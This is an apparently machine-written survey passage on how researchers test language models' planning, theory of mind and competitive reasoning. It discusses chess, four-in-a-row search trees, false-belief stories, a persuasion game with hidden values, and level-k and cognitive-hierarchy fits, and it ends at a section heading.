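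### Weak look-ahead or a lost position?

The models on this ladder date from early 2025 or before. Separating poor planning from other causes of a loss helps when comparing them with newer models. A model can also lose because it sends a reply the software can't read, names an illegal move, or chooses a sensible move for the wrong board position.

Yao and colleagues listed the legal moves in the prompt, and a model lost the game only after ten illegal attempts in one turn. The small model Mistral-7b still lost almost all its chess games this way. (The published figure is labelled 0.962%, but it appears to be a proportion, since it matches 50 losses in 52 games.) Its chess rating of 243, compared with 1395 for o1-preview, is therefore very weak evidence of how well it looks ahead. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally. Of the mistakes, 62.1% were unreadable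 replies and 37.9% were illegal moves.

Even an illegal move can have several causes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sorts the errors of models trained specifically on chess, and only two types clearly indicate that the model has the board position wrong. Others, such as moving a rook diagonally, could also come from not knowing the rules or from misremembering earlier moves.

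Newer general-purpose models make fewer of these basic mistakes. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examined chess commentary and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided errors about the current position. Without tools, however, the continuations they wrote became inconsistent after several moves. Tools that checked legality and reported where the pieces stood removed most low-level errors across the models tested. The remaining mistakes were mainly tactical, such as overlooking a defence. Because the tools supply the position but leave the look-ahead to the model, they help separate the two problems. However, the study examined commentary rather than play, and a model could choose a good move and explain it badly.

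Failing to notice an impossible chess position is weaker evidence that a model can't look ahead, because Stockfish, a chess engine that does look ahead, can fail in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives an example with a white pawn on the first rank, which the rules make impossible. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Stockfish each returned a numerical evaluation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position.

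### Memorised openings and altered games

A model that plays the first ten moves of a famous chess opening perfectly may only be repeating what generations of players worked out. The board would look the same if the model had planned the moves itself. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, point out that chess is unusually vulnerable to this problem because public text is full of opening theory and annotated games. Of the 28 studies of LLMs in their map of chess research, 19 deal with choosing a move, 10 with calculation or look-ahead, and 8 with longer-term planning.

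A tester could have the opponent leave the known opening with a weak move. A model that plans should look for a way to punish it, while one that recites memorized openings may continue with the usual moves. This test isn't decisive, since books also explain how to punish common mistakes.

Altered or newly invented games make it harder for a model to rely on recall. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank, which makes most opening theory useless, and computer-generated games such as those of Shadarevian and colleagues have no published theory. Good play in these games is evidence against word-for-word recall, but it does not prove that the model looks ahead, because general habits such as protecting the king can carry over to a new set-up.

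Ciancarini and Pareschi cite Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on positions annotated by a chess engine and reached grandmaster level without explicit search. They also cite Jenner and colleagues, who found that signals about future moves inside the chess network Leela affect its current move. A simple classifier could recover the best move two turns ahead from those signals. A model that writes nothing down may therefore still be looking ahead, and its moves alone don't show whether it is.

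Failure in an altered game is just as ambiguous, because the model may have misread the new set-up. When Nagar and Tan replaced a description in words with a grid drawn in text characters, the accuracy of their best small model fell from 73% to 44%, although the game had not changed. The models also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only a little more than half the time. A player that searched the game tree would give those boards the same value, but it might still choose different moves when several were equally good.

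ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in interactive environments whose rules it has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55%, although it scored 96.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1, which uses static puzzles. The top scores are strong evidence that the best models can act effectively over many steps in a new environment, but much weaker evidence that they can plan against an opponent, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

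### Does the written plan guide the move?

Reasoning models often write out possible future moves before choosing one. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether those moves affect the choice. Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games of four-in-a-row, in which players can place pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers chose this game partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves and replies mentioned. On a separate set of traces, GPT-5's trees closely matched trees made by people.

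The models' average maximum search depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Earlier research estimated that human players search 4 to 6 plies deep. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a model fitted to people's moves, while the LLM figure counts only what the models wrote. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but extra depth made no significant difference once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves considered. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high produced larger search trees and more wins, although longer reasoning may also have helped it check the board.

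Chen and colleagues then compared ways to predict each move from the written tree. The full-tree method is backward induction:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}h(s) & \text{if the written line ends at } s\\ \max V(s') & \text{if the model is to move}\\ \min V(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here *V* is the value of position *s*, *s′* is any position that can follow it in the tree, and *h* is a quick score based mainly on each side's unfinished rows. The "myopic" method applies *h* right after each possible first move and ignores everything deeper. It predicted every LLM's moves better than the full-tree method did. On turns where only one method predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic method 1,236 times and the full-tree method 512 times. Playing this way in the small game above would be like writing down the reply that makes A worth 0, then choosing A anyway because the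 position after A looks strong.

The myopic method takes some account of the future, because its score counts rows of three and so reflects a threat to complete a row on the next turn. But the score alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Chen and colleagues adapted it from a study of people, whose moves the full search predicted better than the myopic method did. They also removed selected paragraphs from the reasoning and found that the choice of move depended mainly on the shallow parts. This evidence is more direct because it comes from changing the written plan and observing the effect.

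Nagar and Tan describe small models that wrote multi-step plans with a wrong description of the board and still chose the best move. A written plan alone is therefore weak evidence of how a model chose its move. A stronger test would change one of the opponent's predicted replies in the plan and check whether the model's move changes as backward induction requires.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also played in the four-in-a-row tournament, but Chen and colleagues could not include them in the analysis because their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The finding about ignored look-ahead therefore applies only to models with readable traces.

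## Theory of mind

Planning against an opponent can depend on theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and using them to predict or influence their behaviour. Opponent modelling means predicting a particular player's actions from their past moves, and it can work without any idea of what the player believes or wants.

### Counting moves and reading minds

The inspection game shows how far counting can go. An employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer doesn't. An employee can keep a running estimate *p* of the chance of an inspection and update it after each round:

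$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \eta\,(x - p)$$

Here *x* is 1 if the employer has just inspected and 0 if not, and *η* sets how quickly older rounds lose weight. With *η* at 0.3, one inspection raises the estimated chance of inspection from 0.5 to 0.65. The employee can then choose the better reply without knowing why the employer inspects.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this kind of tracking a first-order belief and count it as a simple form of theory of mind. But the belief is only an estimate of a frequency, and the same rule could be used to predict events that involve no mind, such as rain. They call a belief second-order when the player also considers what the opponent is learning. For example, an employee who has just shirked can expect the employer to anticipate more shirking and inspect more often. This is closer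 to theory of mind, because the prediction depends on what the employer has seen.

A tester can check whether a model reasons about what its opponent knows or only extrapolates from past moves by changing the opponent's knowledge while keeping the past moves the same. Suppose an opponent in Kuhn poker has folded nine of the last ten times it faced a bet while holding the Queen. This time, the opponent sees the model's Jack, and the model notices. Based on past moves alone, the model would still predict a fold. If it considers what the opponent now knows, it should predict a call and therefore check instead of betting.

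### Where will Sally look?

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories such as the Sally-Anne story, in which Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away. A first-order question is about what a character believes about the world, such as where Sally thinks the marble is. Sally falsely believes it is still in the basket, so someone who only keeps track of the marble will give the wrong answer. Wimmer and Perner introduced false-belief tasks in 1983 to find out when children begin to understand other people's beliefs.

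A second-order question asks what one character believes about another character's belief. In the original story, the answer to both the first-order and second-order questions is the basket, so a model could get the second-order question right by repeating its first-order answer. The answers differ if Sally secretly watches Anne through a window.

| Question | Sally sees nothing | Sally secretly watches |
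|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | Box | Box |
| Where does Sally think it is? (first-order) | Basket | Box |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? (second-order) | Basket | Basket |

A model can answer correctly without reasoning about beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that it could rely on the simple association that people tend to look for things where they last saw them. This rule gives the right first-order answer in both versions of the story.

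### The dispute over story tests

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the debate that followed when language models began to pass theory-of-mind tests. Kosinski first posted his study of how models perform on these tests in February 2023. For the 2024 version, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks by hand, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

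Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 tests from earlier research and found that it matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. Those tests were probably in GPT-4's training data, so memorisation could explain some of its success. Z. Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote new tasks, and GPT-4 did better than chance but scored about ten percentage points below people on all of them.

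Ullman objected in the same month that Kosinski's first version appeared. He made small changes to standard stories so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one original, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. He gave many examples in which GPT-3.5 passed the original but failed the altered version. Shapira and colleagues (2024) also found that slight changes markedly reduced performance. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023) reported that large models passed the original second-order Sally-Anne test but did not always pass reworded versions.

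These alterations can reveal when a model has learned only that characters in such stories are mistaken. Such a model will answer every original story correctly but fail every version with a transparent bag. Changing the names and objects would not reveal this if the character were still mistaken.

Pi and colleagues (2025) replied to Ullman by examining the models' errors. A reader of the altered story has to infer that the character can see into a transparent bag, and then that someone who sees popcorn will believe the bag contains popcorn. Only the second inference is about beliefs. Pi and colleagues traced many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world, and stating what transparency implies removed many of them. This weakens Ullman's conclusion that the models probably had no theory of mind, but it also means that they often failed to apply it unless told who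 could see what.

Most of this dispute concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. Findings from 2026 on newer models are mixed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes performance more robust. However, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from the same year, by Rocca and colleagues and by Rooy, as evidence that performance is inconsistent on slightly modified stories. Even a model that handled every alteration would show only that it can answer questions about characters it does not interact with.

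### Predicting a player and acting on the prediction

Players in a game have to use their predictions to choose moves. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to other agents during an interaction by responding rationally to what they do. They found that many open models predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to partners with extremely simple strategies. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in their two-player games, where models earned less than they could have by acting on what they had inferred.

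Success against a simple partner is much weaker evidence about theory of mind than failure is. If a partner in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a player who counts moves will soon switch to paper. The player then meets the definition of functional theory of mind without attributing any belief to the partner.

A model's payoffs can also rise without good predictions of its opponent's choices. Sohail and colleagues had models play 150 rounds of the inspection game as the employee, with an algorithm as the employer. The algorithm tracked the models' choices and accounted for what they had learned from its own choices. Some models also played with a prompt asking them to predict the employer's choice before each move.

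| Player | Points per round, ordinary prompt | Points per round, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not tested |

Gemini's payoff rose by more than half, although its predictions were less accurate than coin flips. A likely reason is that the new prompt made the models' choices less repetitive. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in about 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 95%, which is easy for an adaptive employer to punish. Both varied their choices far more when they had to predict first. Across the eight groups of players, those that switched more often tended to earn more.

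Sohail and colleagues also fitted several accounts of learning to the choices to see which predicted them best. The second-order account did so for people, for GPT-5 and for two of the models asked to predict first. Gemini was one of those two, even though its predictions of the employer were less accurate than chance. A good fit therefore shows that a player's choices follow a certain pattern, but it is weak evidence that the player holds the beliefs the account assumes. When the second-order account was used to simulate GPT-5, the simulated player switched choices in 42.6% of rounds, while GPT-5 itself switched in 53.1%.

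GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people in the inspection game, but it clearly beat them at rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5 received a written list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds. These advantages could account for some of GPT-5's lead.

### Writing down what a partner is like

If models notice things about a partner but don't use them, having them write those things down may help. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues tested this idea in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*. After each round, their agent rates its partner from 1 to 7 on four warmth traits, such as trustworthiness, and four competence traits, such as reliability. The agent cites evidence for each rating, and the ratings go into the prompt for its next move.

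The small model Qwen3-8B played 50 rounds at a time against partners scripted to choose cooperation at a set rate and to succeed at it at a set rate. One of the games was Stag Hunt. In the researchers' example, two players who both hunt a stag get 5 points each, a player who hunts one alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts a hare always earns 2. Hunting the stag therefore earns more on average only if the partner is more than 40% likely to hunt it successfully.

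Abdurahman and colleagues scored the agent with F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The comparison agent reasoned step by step about the same history but wrote no ratings.

| Stag Hunt | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Is the partner competent? | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Is the partner cooperative? | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Did the agent choose the best move? | 0.20 | 0.75 |

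The agent improved much more at choosing moves than on either measure of judging its partner, so the ratings seem to have helped it use what it knew as well as learn more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score for choosing the best move rose only from 0.71 to 0.82. On more realistic group tasks, performance improved by 3% to 29%, depending on the model and the task.

These results are better evidence for opponent modelling than for theory of mind. Each scripted partner is defined by two fixed probabilities, which an agent can estimate by tallying past rounds, and the prompt told the agent which two qualities to look for. Abdurahman and colleagues distinguish stable traits from the passing beliefs and intentions that theory-of-mind methods try to track.

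### A persuasion game with hidden values

The MindGames task of Moore and colleagues (unrelated to the *MINDGAMES* competition) requires a player to find out what someone knows and wants and then act on it. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things. In a scenario about AI policy, for example, these are safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target is missing four of them. The persuader may withhold facts but cannot lie.

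The target is a simple program that scores each proposal by its preferences, using the facts it has, and keeps its first choice if there is a tie. Suppose its preferences count against fast development and in favor of public trust, and the persuader's goal is to get it to choose A. The scores in the table are made up, but they fit an example in the paper.

| Facts disclosed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Target's choice |
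|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development, C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Both of these, and B slows development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Praising A is not enough, and telling the target everything leads it to choose B. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see the target's values and knowledge and can win with one message. In the "hidden" condition the persuader has to ask. The target answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. A persuader who discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

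$$P(\text{win}) = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right].$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both facts that help B. The bracket is the chance of then mentioning both facts that the persuader needs. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues used 10% as a generous baseline.

In the 2025 experiment, 124 people won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games, but its win rate in hidden games was not significantly above the 10% baseline. The exact hidden rate is unclear because the gaps reported in the paper imply both 18% and 10%. In the 2026 follow-up, the newer o3 won 65% of revealed games and 6% of hidden ones.

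The models' main mistake was disclosing too much and asking too little. In hidden games, o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed about 0.5. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in roughly 40% of games, and none of the models did so in more than 23%. When the researchers made o1-preview choose between asking and disclosing on every turn, it won 80% of 20 hidden games, about the same rate as when it could see what the target knew and valued from the start.

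The model could therefore use the answers once it had them, which suggests that the problem was less its capability to reason about the target than its propensity to ask questions. Moore and colleagues argue instead that asking the right questions is essential to theory of mind, because noticing what information is missing requires a model of the other person. Merely hinting that questions might help did not improve the success rate, which gives their view some support. But a person who understands others well can also forget to ask, so the low hidden score does not show which explanation is right. In the follow-up, Moore and colleagues list other possible causes, including weak multi-step planning and a target that is unusually unhelpful in conversation.

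### Persuading people instead of a program

The follow-up also replaced the program with people. In one experiment they played a role with assigned values, and in another they acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Persuader | Target | Won, hidden | Won, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Program | 29% | 22% |
| o3 | Program | 6% | 65% |
| People | Person with assigned values | 34% | 35% |
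| o3 | Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% |
| People | Person with own values | 37% | 54% |
| o3 | Person with own values | 43% | 94% |

o3 went from losing almost every hidden game to winning about half of them, without asking more questions. It asked 0.4 per hidden game when the human target had assigned values, compared with 4.7 against the program. Moore and colleagues also checked what the program would have done with the same disclosures. It would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those hidden games.

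In the games with assigned values, the human targets made the same choice as the program would have made 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time and a better one 19% of the time. They almost never chose worse, so carelessness alone does not explain why their choices differed from the program's. People could tell the persuader what they wanted without being asked, and when two options were equally good for them, they could choose the one the persuader preferred. When targets acted on their own values, a persuader could also try to change those values.

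The percentages for human targets are rough. The researchers excluded about 60% of the games, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the target's values, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. The fall from 65% to 6% against the program is more reliable because each condition had about 200 games and none of these exclusions. But it applies to a model from April 2025, and later models may ask more questions.

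### When a habit is enough

Under a functional definition, a language model has theory of mind if its behaviour is consistent with holding, updating and using models of others. This definition is broader than the one Riemer and colleagues use, and it avoids the question of what goes on inside the language model. A persuader in a hidden game would meet the definition by asking what the target values, revising the plan after the answer, and disclosing only the facts that matter to that target.

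Habits can produce the same behaviour as reasoning about other minds. Expecting people to look for things where they last saw them gives the right answer about Sally in the false-belief test, varying one's choices helps against an employer who tracks them, and supplying plenty of arguments persuades many human targets. Moore and colleagues call such learned links between cues and behaviour associative theory of mind. They contrast it with causal theory of mind, in which a player understands that beliefs and desires produce behaviour and can plan to change them. They attribute the associative kind to o3 but acknowledge that behaviour alone does not identify the mechanism.

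The objection applies to people as well. Human persuaders asked 6.1 questions per hidden game against the program, but only 1.6 against a person with assigned values and 1.3 against a person with their own values. The information they disclosed in the assigned-value games would have convinced the program only 2% of the time. People also seem to use simpler methods when those are enough. If relying on habits ruled out theory of mind, most everyday human persuasion would not count as using it. It is more useful to ask whether a player can do something else when the habit stops working, as people did in 29% of hidden games against the program.

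Asking players for their beliefs during a game gives testers more information than the final result alone. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with 21 model families in more than 8,700 games based on Among Us, in which crew members try to identify hidden impostors. Models that were better at detecting impostors also had higher crew ratings, with a correlation of 0.81. This makes it more plausible that accurate beliefs help crew members win, although generally stronger models could be better at both. A more direct test would, partway through a game, change what one player has seen, then check whether the other players' stated beliefs about that player change and whether their votes change with those beliefs.

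## Competition and depth of reasoning

Competitive reasoning means finding a good response to a rival who is also looking for one. Such a rival is harder to predict than someone with fixed habits, because their move depends on what they expect the player to do. A competitive disposition is a wish to beat the rival, even if that means ending up with less. Suppose a player can choose between 10 points for each side and 8 points for itself and 2 for the rival. A player who only wants points takes the 10, and a strongly competitive one takes the 8. Neither has to predict the rival's move, because the rival makes no choice.

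Many games can't distinguish a player who wants a high payoff from one who wants to finish ahead of the others. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had small and mid-sized Qwen 2.5 models play a four-player version of Public Good, in which each token put into the shared pot pays every player 0.4 tokens. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens while each of the others gains 0.4, so keeping everything is best for both kinds of player. When the prompt described the game in competitive terms, larger models contributed less and smaller models contributed more. Teo's explanation is that only the larger models understood the description. The result is little evidence of whether any model is competitive without such a prompt.

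### Guessing what others will guess

Economists often describe competitive reasoning with the level-k model, which counts how many times a player has thought "they will do this, so I should do that". The standard example is the game of guessing two thirds of the average. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks at random from 0 to 100, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and names two thirds of 50, or 33.3. Level 2 responds to level 1 with 22.2, and level 3 responds to level 2 with 14.8. In general, level *k* names

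$$l_k = 50\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k.$$

The numbers shrink towards 0, the equilibrium.

But the equilibrium answer does badly against shallow players. The table shows what happens to an eleventh player when five of the others name 50 and five name 33.3.

| Eleventh player's number | Two thirds of the average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 (level 1) | 27.3 | Ties with five others |
| 22.2 (level 2) | 26.6 | Wins |
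| 14.8 (level 3) | 26.2 | Loses to those who named 33.3 |
| 0 (equilibrium) | 25.3 | Finishes last |

The best player here thinks one step further than the level-1 players. Distance from equilibrium is therefore a poor measure of skill, although Zhang and Sarkar note that one benchmark uses it to score this game. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which people guessed about 37 on average and leading models about 18. Two thirds of 37 is about 25, so a model in a group of such people would have done better with a higher guess.

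The two-player version is an exception. The smaller number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 can never lose. Kader and Lee estimated that OpenAI's o1 reasoned about seven steps deep in this version, its highest result in any game. But a player who notices that the smaller number wins can choose 0 without predicting the rival's choice.

### Mixed rivals and noisy choices

Level-k players assume that everyone else is exactly one level below them. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player at step *k* instead expects a mixture of all the lower steps:

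$$s_k = p\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} f_k(j)\,s_j, \qquad f_k(j)=\frac{\tau^j/j!}{\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\tau^m/m!}.$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the number named at step *j*, *p* is the multiplier (two thirds), *f<sub>k</sub>*(*j*) is the share of rivals that a step-*k* player expects to be at step *j*, and *τ* is the average number of steps in the population. With *τ* at 1.5, a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Their average guess would be 40, so the player names 26.7. A step-3 player names 23.9, and guesses level off at about 22.3 with further steps, because even players who reason many steps ahead expect some rivals to reason only a few. A guess of 22.2 takes two steps in the level-k model, but no player in this version of the cognitive hierarchy guesses that low.

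*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) connects the two models with a single parameter that controls how much weight a player gives to the lower steps. At one extreme the player considers only the step just below, as in the level-k model, and at the other the player considers the full mixture of lower steps.

Neither model explains why a player sometimes picks a slightly worse action. The logit quantal response formula does this by making better actions more likely without making them certain:

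$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda U(b)}}.$$

*U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, and the sum runs over all available actions. When *λ* is 0, every action is equally likely, and as *λ* grows, the player becomes almost certain to choose the best one. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's expectations also match the other players' actual choice probabilities.

The fitted *λ* measures how closely a player's choices follow payoffs, and its value depends on the payoffs' units. If one action pays 5 dollars and another pays 4, a player with a *λ* of 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. If the tester writes the same payoffs as 500 and 400 cents and the player's choices stay the same, the fitted *λ* falls to 0.01. Testers can avoid this by rescaling each game's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, but a player with a given *λ* will still make more mistakes in games where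 the second-best action pays nearly as much as the best.

Sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can also change *λ*. A language model chooses each word or number with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*z*/*T*</sup>, where *z* is the model's internal score for that option and *T* is the temperature. If a model answers with a single number and its scores rise in proportion to the payoffs, halving the temperature doubles the fitted *λ* without any change in the model. The relationship is less direct when the model writes out its reasoning first, because temperature then affects every word. Kader and Lee tried temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and found little effect on estimated depth.

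Raising the temperature also cannot make one model's answers vary the way a human population's do. Human guesses cluster around several numbers because people reason to different depths. Teo found that a higher temperature only spread each model's guesses more widely around a single number. So when testers fit a cognitive hierarchy to a hundred answers from the same model, *τ* describes how that model's answers vary, not a mixture of shallow and deep thinkers.

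### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Kader and Lee asked each of their six models for 100 independent answers or sets of answers per game. They used the guessing game and a two-player version of it in which each player has a different multiplier and range of numbers. In the third game, two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the rival also receives a bonus of 20. Level 0 asks for 20, level 1 for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on. The table gives the estimates of *τ*.

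| Player | Guess two thirds | Guess four thirds | Different multipliers | Request 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.00 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
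| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The reasoning models had a clear lead in the game with different multipliers. Kader and Lee left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash because they could not work out the best response in that game even when told the other player's choice. In the request game, people did better than every model. Some of the estimates are shaky. The 95% interval for Claude 4 Sonnet in the first game runs from 0.00 to 4.23, and the human estimate of 0.00 is hard to reconcile with an average guess of about 37, which suggests that at least some people took a step or two of reasoning.

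Kader and Lee's method may also underrate skilled play in the request game, because it treats requests of 15 or less as random. In equilibrium, a player has to mix requests so that the rival can't predict them, and should request 15 a quarter of the time.

The models also played the guessing game for ten rounds in groups of eleven copies, seeing the average after each round. All but Gemini 1.5 Flash ended close to 0, and Kader and Lee conclude that feedback can teach models higher-order reasoning. But thinking one step ahead each round is enough to get close to 0. If every copy starts at 33.3 and then names two thirds of the last average, the group reaches 0.9 by round ten.

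### Twenty-two models and thirteen games

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 one-shot games, with 30 runs of each game. They combined the cognitive hierarchy with quantal response by setting

$$\lambda_k = \gamma k,$$

where *γ* adjusts for the game's context. A level-3 player is thus three times as sensitive to payoffs as a level-1 player, and a level-0 player chooses at random. They estimated *τ* and *γ* separately for each game. o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were strongest overall, but no model led everywhere. The table gives *τ* for five of the models in three versions of a zero-sum game and three games that reward cooperation.

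| Model | Zero-sum, basic | Zero-sum, high stakes | Zero-sum, low stakes | Cooperation games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 3.13 | 0.63 to 2.80 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.60 | 1.44 | 3.89 | 0.92 to 3.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 1.94 | 0.73 | 0.14 to 1.51 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.43 | 0.00 | 3.43 | 0.13 to 1.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.23 | 3.55 to 4.23 |

Granite, a small model, went from no steps of reasoning to more than three when the stakes changed, so *τ* does not measure a stable trait. People's depth of reasoning can also vary between games. DeepSeek-R1's low scores in the zero-sum games are ambiguous too, because good play in such games may require mixing actions unpredictably, and the fit can misclassify this as the random play of level 0.

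There may also be too little data for the method. In a symmetric game with two actions, thirty runs give only one useful number, the share of runs in which the model chose the first action. Many pairs of *τ* and *γ* can fit that share equally well. In one game with uncertain opponents, six of the 22 models had the same estimate, 4.225, at the top of the scale. They probably all chose the same action in every run, in which case the fit could not rank them.

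Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not consistently increase their estimated depth of reasoning. In the basic zero-sum game, it raised Claude 3 Opus's estimate from 1.13 to 4.26 but lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51. Giving a model a persona could also change the estimate, which was higher for GPT-4o with female personas than with male ones in the same games.

### When cooperation looks like shallow thinking

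Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *CHBench* that testers should estimate depth of reasoning instead of counting payoffs, because a weaker player can earn more than a stronger one. In their example, one player chooses at random and earns 3 points on average, while a rival who predicts this and responds perfectly earns only 0.5. The payoff rules are the same for both players, but the rival's best response helps the random player more than it helps the rival. Payoffs are still informative if testers compare players who face the same opponent. Against the random player, the rival's 0.5 is better than the −1/6 it would have earned by playing the equilibrium strategy.

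Liu and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, play each other in 15 games for 30 rounds each. Four games were classics such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the other eleven had randomly generated payoffs. In the level-k fit, the models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13. Showing them the earlier rounds raised every model's level, to between 1.03 and 1.54. Letting them discuss the game with an advisor, played by a copy of the same model, lowered the level of every model except DeepSeek.

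Liu and colleagues suggest that advisors may have encouraged cooperation, which they call potentially suboptimal. But cooperation is not necessarily a failure to think ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, betrayal is the best response to either of the other player's choices, so levels 1, 2 and 3 all betray. A level-k fit can therefore explain cooperation only as random play or a mistake, even when the model cooperated to gain more over 30 rounds.

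The estimates varied little between opponents, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the measure is robust. In the basic condition, though, the prompt contained no information about the opponent, so the model had nothing to adapt to. The models' ranking also depended on which theory was fitted. Llama ranked first in the level-k fit but third in the cognitive hierarchy fit.

The prompts in CHBench also allowed models to reply only with a number. *TMGBench* shows how much such direct answers can lower accuracy. It asks models to name the equilibria, if any, in each of the 144 types of two-player game in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes without ties. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 14.9% when it answered directly to 74.0% when it reasoned step by step. With direct answers, o3-mini scored 93.4%, deepseek-reasoner 98.8% and Qwen3-32B 99.1%, so the basic test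 no longer separates strong models.

The benchmark also has story versions of each game, set in fields such as business and law. Several models did worse on these than on the plain versions. In games with no equilibrium, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to less than a quarter of its plain-version score. In another test, models had to solve three, five or ten games at once, and accuracy fell as the number grew. The scoring alone would produce such a drop, because one error makes the whole set count as wrong. A model that solves 95% of single games would get all ten right about 60% of the time.

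TMGBench covers many kinds of conflict and shared interest, but it tests whether models can name an equilibrium, which is a different task from responding to a rival who may not play it. The games are also too simple to measure depth of reasoning, because players can either solve them within two rounds of ruling out bad actions or not solve them that way at all.

### Does a level-3 answer take three steps?

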